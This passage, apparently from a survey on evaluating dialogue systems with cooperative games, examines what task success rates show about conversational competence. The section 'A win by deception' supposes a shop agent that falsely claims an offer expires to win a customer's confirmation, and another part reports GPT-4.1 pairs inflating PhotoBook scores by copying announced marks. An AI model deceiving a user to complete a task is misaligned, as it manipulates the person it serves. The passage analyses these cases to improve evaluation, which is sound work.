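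| Content words shared with a person's conversation in the same game | 42.4% | 34.5% | | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Linguistic divergence | | | | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The two systems are less than three points apart in success, but one has almost twice the divergence of the other. Across the systems and games in the study, the correlation between divergence and success was below 0.15.

The score sets human language at 0, but two people who look at the same picture use different words, so a second person would also have a gap in the row for shared words. All five parts measure only surface features of the text, as Testoni and Bernardi acknowledge. A program that picked human-written questions at random would therefore do well on the first four rows and still be useless as a player. Testoni and Bernardi also acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the score with people's judgements of quality.

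The clearest example of a system winning without rich language comes from MutualFriends, a game in which two players look for the one friend on both their lists. A system playing with a copy of itself won 98% of its games, while people won 82%. The system used 51% of the vocabulary available to it, compared with 65% for people, and its choice of words was less varied. The useful facts in the game are names of schools, subjects and employers, so a player needs few other words. A program is also probably better than a person at remembering which friends it has ruled out.

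### Keeping the version that wins most

Developers train a system on the same human conversations many times and usually keep the version that wins most often. Testoni and Bernardi followed one system for each of three games, for up to 100 passes through the data. In all three games, success peaked well before the language stopped improving. Later versions repeated fewer questions and used more of the vocabulary, but developers would usually discard them because they didn't win more often.

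Guessing is easier to learn than asking questions. In GuessWhat?!, the guesser picks one of at most 20 objects, while the question writer picks every word from a vocabulary of about 4,900. Once the guesser is good enough to use simple questions, better questions add little to the success rate. A developer who cares about both success rate and question quality could keep the latest version of the model whose success rate is within the margin of error of the best.

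In GuessWhich, where the questioner looks for a hidden picture, the conversation hardly affected the result. The questioner reads a caption of the picture before it asks anything, and at that point the system already ranked the right picture near the top. The picture's rank barely changed over the ten questions. When trained on a quarter of the data, the system came close to its best score within five passes. In GuessWhat?!, by contrast, success rose with every question, so that game does depend on the conversation.

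### Questions that rule nothing out

Counting exact repeats misses questions that are useless for other reasons. If the players already know that the target is a dark brown cake, and all the cakes in the picture are dark brown, asking whether it is dark brown again in other words is a wasted turn. Mazuecos and colleagues therefore defined an effective question by what it does to the set of possible targets. If Rₜ is the set of objects still possible after question t, then

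Rₜ = the objects in Rₜ₋₁ that would get the same answer as the target

and the question is effective if Rₜ is smaller than Rₜ₋₁. In one human game, the picture had seven cows and a wooden stick, and the target was a cow. "Is it a cow?" ruled out the stick. Asking about the big cow in the middle ruled out one more, asking about the left ruled out two, and asking about the front ruled out the last three. The player then asked a fifth question, whether it was the first cow near them on the right, which ruled out nothing.

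The table shows the share of effective questions in lost and won games, which one would expect to be higher in won games. Each program asked five questions per game, and people asked as many as they wanted.

| Questioner | Games won | Effective questions in lost games | Effective questions in won games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative system | 53.7% | 47.8% | 42.6% |
| Reward-trained system | 58.4% | 52.9% | 45.1% |
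| A later system that tracks each object's probability | 64.4% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| People | 84.1% | 54.7% | 57.3% |

All three programs asked a larger share of effective questions in the games they lost. The number of objects could explain much of this result, which Mazuecos and colleagues call surprising. In a picture with three objects, at most two questions can rule out an object, so if a program must ask five, at most 40% of its questions can be effective. With twelve objects, all five questions can be effective, but the game is harder to win. The measure would be fairer if it compared games with the same number of objects, or counted only the questions a player asks while more than one object remains possible.

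The measure also gives no credit for checking. People ended 26% of their games with a question that described the target and nothing else, like the one about the cow on the right. No program did so in more than 7.4% of games. People won 95% of the games they ended this way and 80% of the others. This doesn't prove that checking causes wins, because a player who already knows the answer finds it easier to describe the target exactly. Still, a question can be sensible even if it rules nothing out.

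### Finding shared photographs

The GuessWhat?! systems were small networks that could only play that game. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, looked for the same problem in general-purpose models that can read images. They used PhotoBook, a game in which two players have three photographs each and can't see the other's. After talking, each player marks each of their own photographs as common (the partner has it too) or different. Each correct mark earns a point, so a pair can earn 6 points in a round and 18 in a three-round game.

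Three models each played 50 games with copies of themselves, and the table compares them with human pairs. A player who marks photographs at random gets half of them right on average, so the third column gives the score corrected for a chance level of 9 points.

| Pair | Score (of 18) | Corrected for chance | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 85% | 338 | 74 |
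| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 67% | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 50% | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 40% | 806 | 15 |

People wrote fewer than five words per turn on average, and GPT-4.1 wrote about 55. Human pairs mentioned a detail, got a reaction and adjusted, whereas pairs of GPT-4.1 copies exchanged long descriptions of whole photographs. People's scores also improved from round to round, while GPT-4.1's and Claude's fell.

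GPT-4.1 earned part of its score without comparing photographs. The models often announced their marks during the conversation, and the partner then gave the same marks. Suppose one player has a dog, a bus and a pizza, in that order, and the other has a bus, a dog and a cake. For both players the right marks are common, common, different, so copying earns full points. If the second player's photographs come in the order cake, dog, bus, that player's right marks are different, common, common, and copying gets only the middle one right.

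The two players always have the same number of shared photographs, so if their answer keys differ, they differ in exactly two of the three places. A player who copies a partner's fully correct answers therefore gets three right when the keys match and one right when they don't. The keys matched in 56 of 150 rounds, or 37%.

Imai and colleagues compared scores in rounds where the keys matched with scores in rounds where they differed. For people, the difference was less than 0.1 points. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more when the keys matched, about half the 2-point difference that would result if one player were always right and the other always copied. If we count only the rounds in which the keys differed, GPT-4.1's average falls from 15.0 to about 13.8, close to GPT-4o-mini's overall score. That may be somewhat too harsh, because copying loses points in those rounds.

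A rewritten prompt reduced the difference to 0.26 points. It told the models not to reveal or hint at their provisional marks, and to commit to an answer only when they were confident about all three photographs. It also explained that one player's Image 1 could be the other's Image 3, which the original prompt had left out. Some of the apparent deference to the partner may therefore have been a misunderstanding of the numbering. Because the new prompt changed several things at once, it is unclear which instruction mattered most.

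### The case against judging by resemblance

At least for games, there are good reasons to doubt Testoni and Bernardi's premise that a good dialogue system should be indistinguishable from a person. People keep their messages short because typing takes effort, and a program has no such reason. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 instances play a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other finds it among 20. GPT-5's messages averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people. Human pairs gradually replaced their descriptions with names like "the batman" and ended up using about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 stayed near 90%. But the instructions did not penalize length, and the GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds (people succeeded in 99.8%), so describing a shape fully every time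 is a reasonable way to play such a game.

The rules of the test can also make human-like play pointless. Human players of GuessWhat?! received a small penalty for every question and could guess whenever they were ready. The programs had to ask five or eight questions, whether or not they needed them. A program that must ask eight questions and identifies the target after three loses nothing by repeating itself for the other five. In the doughnut game, by contrast, the system started repeating itself while it still had several doughnuts to choose from.

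In the PhotoBook study, Imai and colleagues used a program that compares text with images to measure how closely each description matched its photograph. People scored highest in the game, but their descriptions matched the photographs least because they stopped describing what both players already knew. Judging descriptions by how closely they matched would therefore have ranked the best players last. An overall comparison with human text was not much better as a guide, since it placed GPT-4o-mini closest to people although GPT-4.1 won more points, even with its copying. Deriu and colleagues had already called human-likeness a "very coarse-grained" standard for systems without a task, and it seems at least as coarse for task-based systems.

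However, there is evidence that better conversation would have won more games. Testoni and Bernardi gave one of their GuessWhat?! systems human conversations about the same pictures and let it make only the final guess. It won 60.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% when it asked its own questions. When they kept the human questions but had the usual program answer them, success fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the questions.

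They trace part of this to rare words, which occur fewer than 15 times in the training data. These words make up 55% of the vocabulary, and people used at least one in 10% of the test games. The system won 45.0% of those games with its own questions, compared with 53.3% overall. In one game, a person asked whether the target was a pancake. The system, which doesn't produce that word, asked about pizza, followed up on it and guessed wrong.

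Learning these words might not have won those games. The games also had more objects in the picture, and more of the same kind as the target, which makes them harder for any player. Even when the system was given the human questions, including the rare words, it won only 48.7% of these games, so it would have to learn to understand the words as well as use them. Sometimes it did better without the rare words. In a game about sandwiches, a person asked whether the target had an orange toothpick in it, and the system guessed wrong from that conversation. When the system asked its own questions, it asked whether the sandwich was on the right, and won. The evidence that better questions win more games is therefore stronger than the evidence that rarer words do.

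### Measures that don't depend on resemblance

Some process measures avoid the dispute because they are based on the goal or on what a partner can do with the conversation. Counting the distinct words in a system's questions doesn't avoid it, and neither does measuring how much the questions differ from human transcripts. Repeating a question is a fault only when the system still has something to find out.

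For yes/no questions, the best-founded measure is expected information, which the questioner of Lee and colleagues used to choose what to ask. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, applied it to a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for hidden ships by asking a partner questions or firing at squares. If a share p of the boards that are still possible would give the answer yes, and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, a question is worth

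information = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

bits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With ε at 0.1, a question that splits the boards in half is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1, and one whose answer is already certain is worth nothing. Because the captain allows for wrong answers, no board ever becomes impossible just because of one reply. A question that checks an earlier answer can therefore still be worth something, which Mazuecos and colleagues' measure doesn't allow for.

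By this standard, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had no value. GPT-5 and people rarely asked such questions, so stronger models have largely overcome this fault of older systems. People still didn't ask the most informative questions available, and scoring systems by how closely they resemble people would have rewarded them for copying that weakness.

Grand and colleagues also tested whether better questions produce better results. They had the two weaker models write several candidate questions and ask the most informative. The share of worthless questions fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o, but the models didn't use the information well, and their accuracy at hitting ships rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy improved far more when a program also chose the squares by calculating which were most likely to hold a ship.

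Another test of a conversation is whether a person can use it to find the target. In *Looking for Confirmations* (2021), Testoni and Bernardi asked ten volunteers to read GuessWhat?! conversations and pick out the target. Volunteers found it 96.0% of the time from human conversations, 70.8% from those of a standard system, and 77.0% from those of a modified system. The modified system kept a current best guess and chose the question most likely to strengthen it, as people often do when they have a hunch. This also raised the system's own success rate from 47.0% to 51.4% and reduced the share of games with repeated questions from 38.5% to 30.4%.

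Wang and colleagues tested whether partners adapt to each other without asking whether they sound human. Two players who use the same words may have agreed on them, or they may just be describing the same shape. To separate these cases, the researchers matched rounds from different pairs that described the same shape at a similar stage, and measured how often these mismatched partners shared expressions. Real human partners shared expressions in about one turn in five, and mismatched ones rarely did. For GPT-5, the figures were 97.9% for real partners and 98.2% for mismatched ones. The models shared words because they describe shapes in the same way, so their high overlap is not evidence that they had built common ground. The models also failed more often in later rounds, when shared history should make the game easier.

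Researchers can also look at how players respond when something goes wrong. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o instances solve four kinds of puzzle in which each partner lacks something the other has, such as a map or the ability to move. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. A language model then identified 1,621 problems across all the conversations, including the successful ones, or about four per conversation. Ignoring feedback and repeating an approach that had already failed was a key sign that a pair would lose.

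The researchers wrote instructions to prevent each of six types of problem, and the pairs then solved 70.5% of 200 more puzzles. This suggests the problems caused some of the losses, although the instructions may also have helped in other ways. The judge was GPT-4o as well, and it may have been more likely to find faults in a conversation when it could see that the conversation failed.

Message length is harder to judge. Extra words matter little when two programs talk to each other, but a person has to read them. Shorter messages aren't always better, though, because outsiders may not understand them. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models developed short shared names for things when training rewarded both success and brevity. It also tests how hard such language is for outsiders to understand.

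A model's faults in conversation can do more harm when its partner is a person than when its partner is another copy of the model. In Zeng and colleagues' basket-matching game, pairs of GPT-5.2 lost about 5 points of accuracy per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. Some people asked clarifying questions, got no useful reply and gave up. Part of the fall came from GPT-5.2 describing baskets in the wrong order. People rated GPT-5.2 below 3 out of 5 on average as a partner, while people who had worked with another person rated that partner between 4.25 and 4.88 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability.

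## What task success shows about conversational competence

Pairs of players can win a game while talking badly, yet evaluators often infer that a system that wins 80% of its games must be able to converse. This inference depends on four premises. Each premise is open to an objection, and each needs a different control to test it.

| Premise | Objection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Winning took information that only the conversation carried | The players guessed, or one message would have been enough | Remove the conversation, or all of it except one message |
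| This system earned the win | The partner did the work | Swap the partner, and swap the system |
| Conversational skill produced the win | The system saw well, reasoned well or was lucky | Vary sight, reasoning and luck separately |
| The skill carries over to other goals and people | The system suits this game or this kind of partner | Use several unlike games, and human partners |

An evaluator who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴).

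### Taking the conversation away

In the simplest control, the players guess without talking, which gives the chance level. But a pair that beats chance may have needed only one message, with no reply. In the reference game with three pictures, A could write a description on a card and leave the room, and B could still pick the target. The game requires A to describe a picture and B to understand the description, but B never has to ask a question and A never has to clear up a misunderstanding.

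*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) classifies games by how much exchange they need. A game is level-0 interactive if one player can reach a given score alone, level-1 if a single message from the partner is enough, and so on. The level depends on the message length limit, because without one the partner could write out everything they know.

The researchers turned this idea into a control by giving each player 128 tokens for the whole game, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player summarises what they know and the other answers. Players with sixteen turns can split the same summary across their turns and ignore the replies, so extra turns should never hurt, and should help players who use the replies.

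Extra turns seldom helped the models. In one game, each player sees one picture, and the pair has to answer a question about both. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 61.5% of the time with two turns and 58.8% with sixteen. With 1,000 rounds per game, that fall could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. In games where one player describes a picture and the other picks it out, all five models did worse with more turns, mainly because they stopped early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average in one of these games, and newer Gemini models showed similar trends. The lower scores with more turns may partly be due to the difficulty of writing useful messages in 16 tokens. Still, the 61.5% measures how well the model writes and reads a summary, and hardly measures its ability to converse.

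Extra turns clearly helped players win a game much like MutualFriends, in which two players look for the one person on both their lists. Many of these wins were luck. In one, Alice happened to mention the right person in her last message, and Bob selected that person without checking every detail. Information can also pass through the chat without the players doing what the game is meant to test, as happened with the copied answers in PhotoBook.

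### A partner who does all the work

A system that carries out whatever it has understood and replies "Done, what next?" to every message could still succeed in nearly every game if its partner patiently describes each step and corrects each mistake.

In *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (Jeknić, Schlangen and Koller, 2024), two players saw the same drawing of a room, but with five loose objects in different places on each screen. They had to put each object in the same spot without seeing each other's screen. The researchers built an agent that asked its human partner for instructions and otherwise only reacted. GPT-3.5 reduced each instruction to an object, a landmark and a direction, such as the hat above the fridge, and fixed rules moved the object.

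An agent that never made a suggestion averaged 84.17 points out of 100 with ten human partners. The score depends on how far apart the two copies of each object end up. If a score of 0 means the greatest possible distance, players who placed everything at random would average about 67, because two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart. On that scale, the agent still got about halfway from random placement to a perfect score.

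An evaluator can measure what a dialogue system contributes to task success by replacing it with a passive stand-in and keeping the same partners. If the real system scores 88 and the stand-in 84, the system's contribution is four points.

Swapping a model's partner can change its score even more. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models puzzles in which each saw only part of the information, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, averaged 0.352 when paired with a copy of itself.

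| GPT-4.1-nano's partner | The partner with its own copy | The mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.72 to 0.73 |

GPT-4.1-nano's score doubled, although the model itself did not change. Each mixed pair also scored above the midpoint between its two members' scores, so the stronger partner made up for more than half of the difference.

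The order of speaking matters too. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, paired models to find a route through a maze, giving each a map with about half of the cells hidden. The pair of o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 wrote first, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. When it wrote second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also raised the scores of weak models that then continued without it. Because one message from a partner may largely determine the score in such a game, an evaluator should vary which model starts as well as which models are paired.

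People also differ in how well they work with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that this ability is separate from the ability to solve the same problems alone. Theory of mind, the skill of working out what someone else knows and wants, predicted only the ability to work with an AI. Two groups of people who are equally good at a puzzle could therefore give the same system different success rates. The researchers also infer that people adapt to the AI while current models don't yet adapt to people, so when a pair succeeds, much of the adjustment may come from the person.

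### Separating conversation from sight, reasoning and luck

A model can lose a maze game because it can't communicate or because it can't solve mazes. An evaluator can tell these apart by having the model do the same task alone.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent on telephone support with a simulated customer. The customer's mobile data has stopped working, and the agent has to find the cause. Some remedies, such as turning off airplane mode, are on the customer's phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through them. In a second version, the agent controls the phone itself. Success was around 20% lower when the agent had to guide the customer. The agent needed to know the same remedies in both versions, so the difference measures the effect of having to work through the customer.

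Sun and colleagues added a third condition to better isolate the effect of conversation. They tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle. Depending on the condition, a single model saw the whole puzzle, a single model saw both partial versions, or two copies of a model saw one partial version each and had to talk. In a scheduling puzzle, for example, each copy had the availability of half the participants.

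| Kind of puzzle | One model, whole puzzle | One model, both parts | Two copies, one part each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relations, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On spatial puzzles, pairs of players scored 0.322 lower than a model with the whole puzzle. Having to combine two partial maps accounted for 0.049 of this gap. The other 0.273, or 85%, appeared when different players held the two maps. This second share was 86% for relations and 80% for constraints.

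Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four habits. Models stated facts that neither player had, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't combine the two players' facts before answering, and accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. Instructing the models to avoid all four recovered about 38% of the loss. This suggests that the habits caused some of the failures, though telling a model to recompute an answer improves its reasoning as well as its conversation.

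The loss in score from working with a copy instead of alone shrank steadily as capability rose across the 11 models. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and about 0.93 with a copy. The loss may well be even smaller for models released since.

Comparing success alone with success in a pair can reverse a judgement about which of two systems converses better. Suppose system A solves 90% of puzzles alone and 60% in a pair, while system B solves 60% alone and 55% in a pair. A is the more successful partner, but its success rate falls by a third when it has to talk, while B's falls by a twelfth. A company choosing a partner for its staff might still prefer A, but a researcher comparing conversational ability should lean towards B.

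Visual ability and luck also affect task success, so they need separate controls. The evaluator can replace pictures with written descriptions, or reduce the players' visual accuracy by known amounts, as Lee and colleagues did with digit recognition. More possible answers make lucky wins rarer.

### A win by deception

Suppose a shop's agent needs a customer's confirmation before it exchanges her lamp. She wants to compare two models first, but the agent falsely tells her that the offer ends in five minutes, and she confirms. The replacement happens to match the answer key, so the agent scores 1.

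The agent needed conversational skill to notice her hesitation and work out what would end it. But it also left her with a false belief, which is the opposite of building common ground. The success rate is therefore evidence of some of the skills involved in conversational competence, although it does not reflect a serious fault in how the agent uses them.

An evaluator could check whether a system misled its partner by privately asking the partner after the game what they believe and comparing the answers with the facts. In clembench's travel game, a player already answers private questions of this kind between turns. Games with a shared goal give players little reason to deceive, so winning them isn't evidence of honesty. Negotiations do test honesty, because they often reward players for withholding information or deceiving, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

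### Why failure proves no more

Suppose two players hold positions from the same game of chess and have to say which came earlier. A courteous dialogue system might describe its board clearly, ask how many pieces its partner has left and confirm the number, then miscount its own pieces and give the wrong answer. Another courteous system might apologise, agree with everything and never ask about the pieces. Both score 0, but only the second fails because of how it converses.

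A dialogue system can also fail a task because its conversation partner made a mistake. Barres and colleagues checked the simulated customers in their tests and found errors in 40% of conversations in the retail tasks taken from τ-bench, with critical errors in 12%. In the telephone tasks, where software limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. The simulated customer therefore caused some of the agent's recorded failures in both sets.

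The four controls apply to losses as much as to wins. The evaluator should ask whether the conversation could have carried the needed information, whether a better partner would have won, whether the system can do the task alone, and whether it fails in other games too.

How strongly a win or loss indicates conversational skill depends on the game. Suppose a good conversationalist wins a certain game 80% of the time and a poor one 60%, because the partner helps a lot. A single win then raises the odds that the system is good by a third (80/60), and a single loss halves them (20/40). In a much harder game, a good conversationalist might win 20% of the time and a poor one 15%. A loss there hardly changes the odds (80/85). Playing many rounds would establish the system's success rate precisely, but to interpret that rate, the evaluator would still need to know how often good and poor conversationalists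 win the same game.

### Schlangen's model of abilities

Several games are better evidence than one only if they test different abilities. Schlangen proposes choosing games by first listing the abilities needed to use language in a situation, then specifying which of them each game should test. A success rate would then support a claim about those abilities instead of about "understanding" in general.

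The list, which he introduced in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023), has two parts. Speakers draw on five kinds of knowledge:

- the language itself, meaning which forms go with which meanings
- the world, including concepts and familiar routines
- the present situation
- the conversation so far
- the other person's beliefs, wishes and intentions

Four processes keep this knowledge up to date. Speakers interpret what they hear and see bit by bit, establish common ground, learn from the exchange (for instance a new name for an object), and connect words and gestures to things around them. Schlangen illustrates several of these with a household robot whose owner sends it to fetch a cutter from a drawer. The cutter isn't in the drawer with the tools, so the robot shouts back to ask which drawer the owner meant. To do this, it has to interpret the request, compare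 it with the room, notice the mismatch and repair the misunderstanding.

| Type of game | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Reference | Connecting words to objects and agreeing on the situation |
| Information | Knowledge of the world, the situation or both |
| Construction | Coordinating the processes with actions |
| Navigation | Spatial language and complicated situations |
| Negotiation | Coordinating openly about what each player believes and wants |
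| Teaching | Learning during the conversation |

Smaller design choices also affect what a game tests. Players must work harder to establish common ground about unfamiliar objects, and repeated rounds let them develop names for things. Schlangen also ranks such choices by difficulty, placing spoken games above typed ones and changing scenes above fixed ones. If two systems do equally well in one game, the one that does better in a harder version ranks higher.

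Psychologists judge a test partly by whether it looks relevant, resembles everyday use of the ability, and agrees with other tests of the same ability. Schlangen's list, which links games to abilities, makes it possible to check the last of these, since systems that do well in one game about common ground should do well in another. He calls these links only the beginnings of an argument for validity, and also suggests examining a model's internal state. If a game requires a player to track what both sides know, researchers should be able to find that information inside a model that plays it well.

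Collections of games partly follow this plan. *Playpen* (2025), a training environment built on clembench, sorts 15 games by what they test. Taboo and Wordle test language and world knowledge, a version of GuessWhat?! tests how well players establish common ground, and map games test spatial and causal reasoning. *SocialGym* (2026) groups 22 games by how players share information and how they communicate. Ten involve conversation among more than two players.

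There is some evidence that games test abilities that question-and-answer benchmarks miss. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models on seven clembench games, two large question collections and tests of separate mental abilities. Reasoning correlated with success in both games and question collections, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. However, with eight models a Kendall's tau has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, and 22 comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance. The models also ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Momentè and colleagues conclude that game scores alone can't establish an ability and must be paired with separate, controlled tests.

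Sun and colleagues give a reason to doubt that collaboration is a single ability. They omitted each of their four instructions in turn. On spatial puzzles, omitting the instruction to recompute the partner's answer reduced the recovered loss from 27% to 2%. On relations, the important instruction was to say where each fact came from (41% to −2%), and on constraints it was to ask the partner a specific question (53% to 28%). The margins of error are as wide as 38 percentage points, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, success at mazes is weak evidence of skill at scheduling, even though both require two players to share what they know.

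### MeetUp, a game for joint effort

Schlangen's group found with MeetUp that players may not use the ability a game is meant to test. In *MeetUp! A Corpus of Joint Activity Dialogues in a Visual Environment*, Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen (2019) wanted a game in which both players were equally responsible. The players have to meet in a room of a given type, such as a kitchen, in a building with ten rooms that they see as photographs. Four of the rooms are of that type, so the players have to compare descriptions until both are confident enough to end the game. *Grounded Agreement Games* (2019) stresses that both players have the same kind of information, unlike players in games with a questioner and an answerer.

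Success in this game depends on conversation. In 87% of the 430 games, both players ended in the same room of the right type, and in another 10% they ended in different rooms of the right type. If players who reached the right type had each picked one of its four rooms at random, they would have met 25% of the time. They actually met in about 90% of the games where both reached the right type, or 86% after correcting for chance.

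The game did less well at producing joint effort. The more talkative player wrote 2.4 times as many words as the other. The ratio is 2.8 in the Map Task, an older experiment in which one player is assigned to guide the other along a route. Some imbalance is inevitable in games of about 67 words, because one player will write more by chance. But the common strategy of having one player stand still and answer questions probably adds to it. The strategy is sensible because it's easier to find someone who isn't moving.

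A system could learn to win most of its games with human partners who do the searching by standing still and answering, without ever having to propose a plan. The game's designers could see such one-sided play only because they had recorded the players' messages and movements.

### The blocks-world objection

Schlangen raises a much older doubt about his own approach. In the early 1970s, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU conversed about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could move a block on request, answer questions about the scene and ask what the user meant by an ambiguous request. This was a dialogue game by Schlangen's definition, and SHRDLU played it impressively. The philosopher John Haugeland objected in 1985 that the program did well only because its world contained nothing that required real understanding.

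Haugeland's argument depends on a comparison with physics. A physicist can ignore friction because a real wheel differs only slightly from a frictionless one, and the difference has a known source. Haugeland thought everyday life can't be left out in the same way because common sense is lost with it, so the blocks world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck".

Haugeland's objection is a problem for dialogue games because the features he criticised are the ones that make machine scoring possible. Real requests often have no single right answer, and much of the skill is working out what the other person would accept.

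Part of the objection no longer applies. Winograd wrote SHRDLU for its world of blocks and it could do nothing else, whereas a language model reads the rules of a game it wasn't built for and plays with the same general command of language that it uses elsewhere. But the test is still confined to a small world, and a success rate there doesn't show what the model would do in a larger one.

Evaluators can also test how much the simplification matters by adding back one complication at a time, such as unfamiliar objects or a partner who changes their mind, and checking whether the systems rank the same. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap between working alone and working together would be wider in real tasks than in their mazes. If so, failure in a simple game is a bad sign for harder conversations, but a system that does well in the game may still fail in them.

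### Games that respond to these doubts

Jeknić and colleagues tried to prevent the division of labour that MeetUp allowed. In most games the designer fixes the target, and whoever knows it naturally takes charge. In their placement game, any arrangement of the objects is right as long as both players have the same one, so neither player knows the target in advance and they have to agree on it.

Among 73 games between people, one player led throughout in 32.9% and the two took turns in 37.0%. In the rest they changed from one pattern to the other between the two rounds. To measure control of the game, the researchers gave each player a dominance score:

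dominance of A = A's average message length × L(d)

dominance of B = B's average message length × (1 − L(d))

Here A is the player who sent more messages, d is the difference between the players' shares of the messages, and L(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If A sends 60% of the messages and they average 10 words, while B's average 6, then d is 0.2 and L(d) is 0.55. A's dominance is 5.5 and B's is 2.7. Because L(d) can only range from 0.5 to 0.73, the score depends mostly on message length. The researchers acknowledge that it also ignores content, so a long apology counts toward dominance.

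Pairs with a single leader scored lower than the others, so joint effort seems to help in this game, unlike in MeetUp. But some players took the lead when their partner was confused or reluctant to write, and confusion may have caused both the one-sided conversation and the low score. The passive agent's 84 points also show that having to agree on a goal doesn't force both players to contribute, since one can accept whatever the other proposes.

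In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that simpler games bring out only a narrow part of what people do with language. They recorded 18 pairs of people talking as they played Portal 2, a richer video game in which two players have the same abilities and must often act at the same moment to solve a puzzle. In 11.5 hours, the players invented names for strange objects, corrected each other and worked out whose left they meant.

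The game can also record which puzzles a pair has solved, which gives a success rate. But pairs in which at least one player already knew the game solved the puzzles faster. A world complicated enough to answer Haugeland's objection also rewards abilities unrelated to conversation, so a win is harder to attribute to conversational skill. No design removes this trade-off, and evaluators probably need simple games to isolate an ability and complicated ones to see whether it matters.

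*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) combines several of the controls. A Helper sees a pattern of four tiles, and a Worker has to rebuild it from 24 tiles, many of them similar. There are 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 255,024 ways to put four of the tiles in four known places, so a random guess is very unlikely to succeed. Each pair solves four puzzles that use the same tiles in different patterns, so it has time to develop names for them.

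Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker, so the model played both roles. In half of the pairs the Helper could see the Worker's progress, and the other pairs had only the conversation. The researchers counted exact matches with the pattern. They also counted words and had another model label each message as presenting a tile, asking for clarification, repairing a mistake or accepting.

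Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Pairs without one asked for clarification and repaired mistakes less often, though they should have talked more to make up for the missing view, as human pairs did in earlier experiments. In one game, a person asked whether a tile was right, and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next tile. In another, a person told the model to rotate a tile and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Success didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

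People adapted more than the model did. Some started to use the tile numbers that GPT-4.1 needed for its software, such as "ID16", while the model kept writing long descriptions. A success rate alone would have shown that pairs do worse without a shared view, and the labels help explain why. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and its comparison with human pairs relies on earlier experiments. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so the method is more likely to remain useful than the results.

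### What no success rate covers

Some conversation has no goal state to check. In one of Schlangen's examples, a student leaves an exam and greets a friend with "next time", and the friend answers "drinks?". They understand each other perfectly, but nobody could have written down the goal beforehand. Schlangen concedes that not all language use aims at a goal. An evaluator could set a goal for small talk, such as learning three facts about the other person, but that would test interviewing skill instead of small talk.

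Goals can also change during a conversation. A success rate requires the evaluator to fix the goal in advance, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that people often start with only a vague idea of what they want. A good travel agent may help a customer realise that she would rather stay at home, and that conversation would count as a failure if the goal was to book a flight.

A success rate doesn't measure tact either, and it measures honesty only if the test checks what the partner came to believe. Typed games also don't test timing, because a system that takes turns by sending finished messages never has to decide when to speak or stop. In the Portal recordings, by contrast, the typical pause between speakers was about two thirds of a second, and the typical overlap was about half a second.

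Human judgement can cover much of this, which is one reason Schlangen considers play with people the most informative form of evaluation. But he advises against using people's ratings as the only target, because a system could then improve its score by deceiving its partners. He recommends combining ratings with measures of the task.
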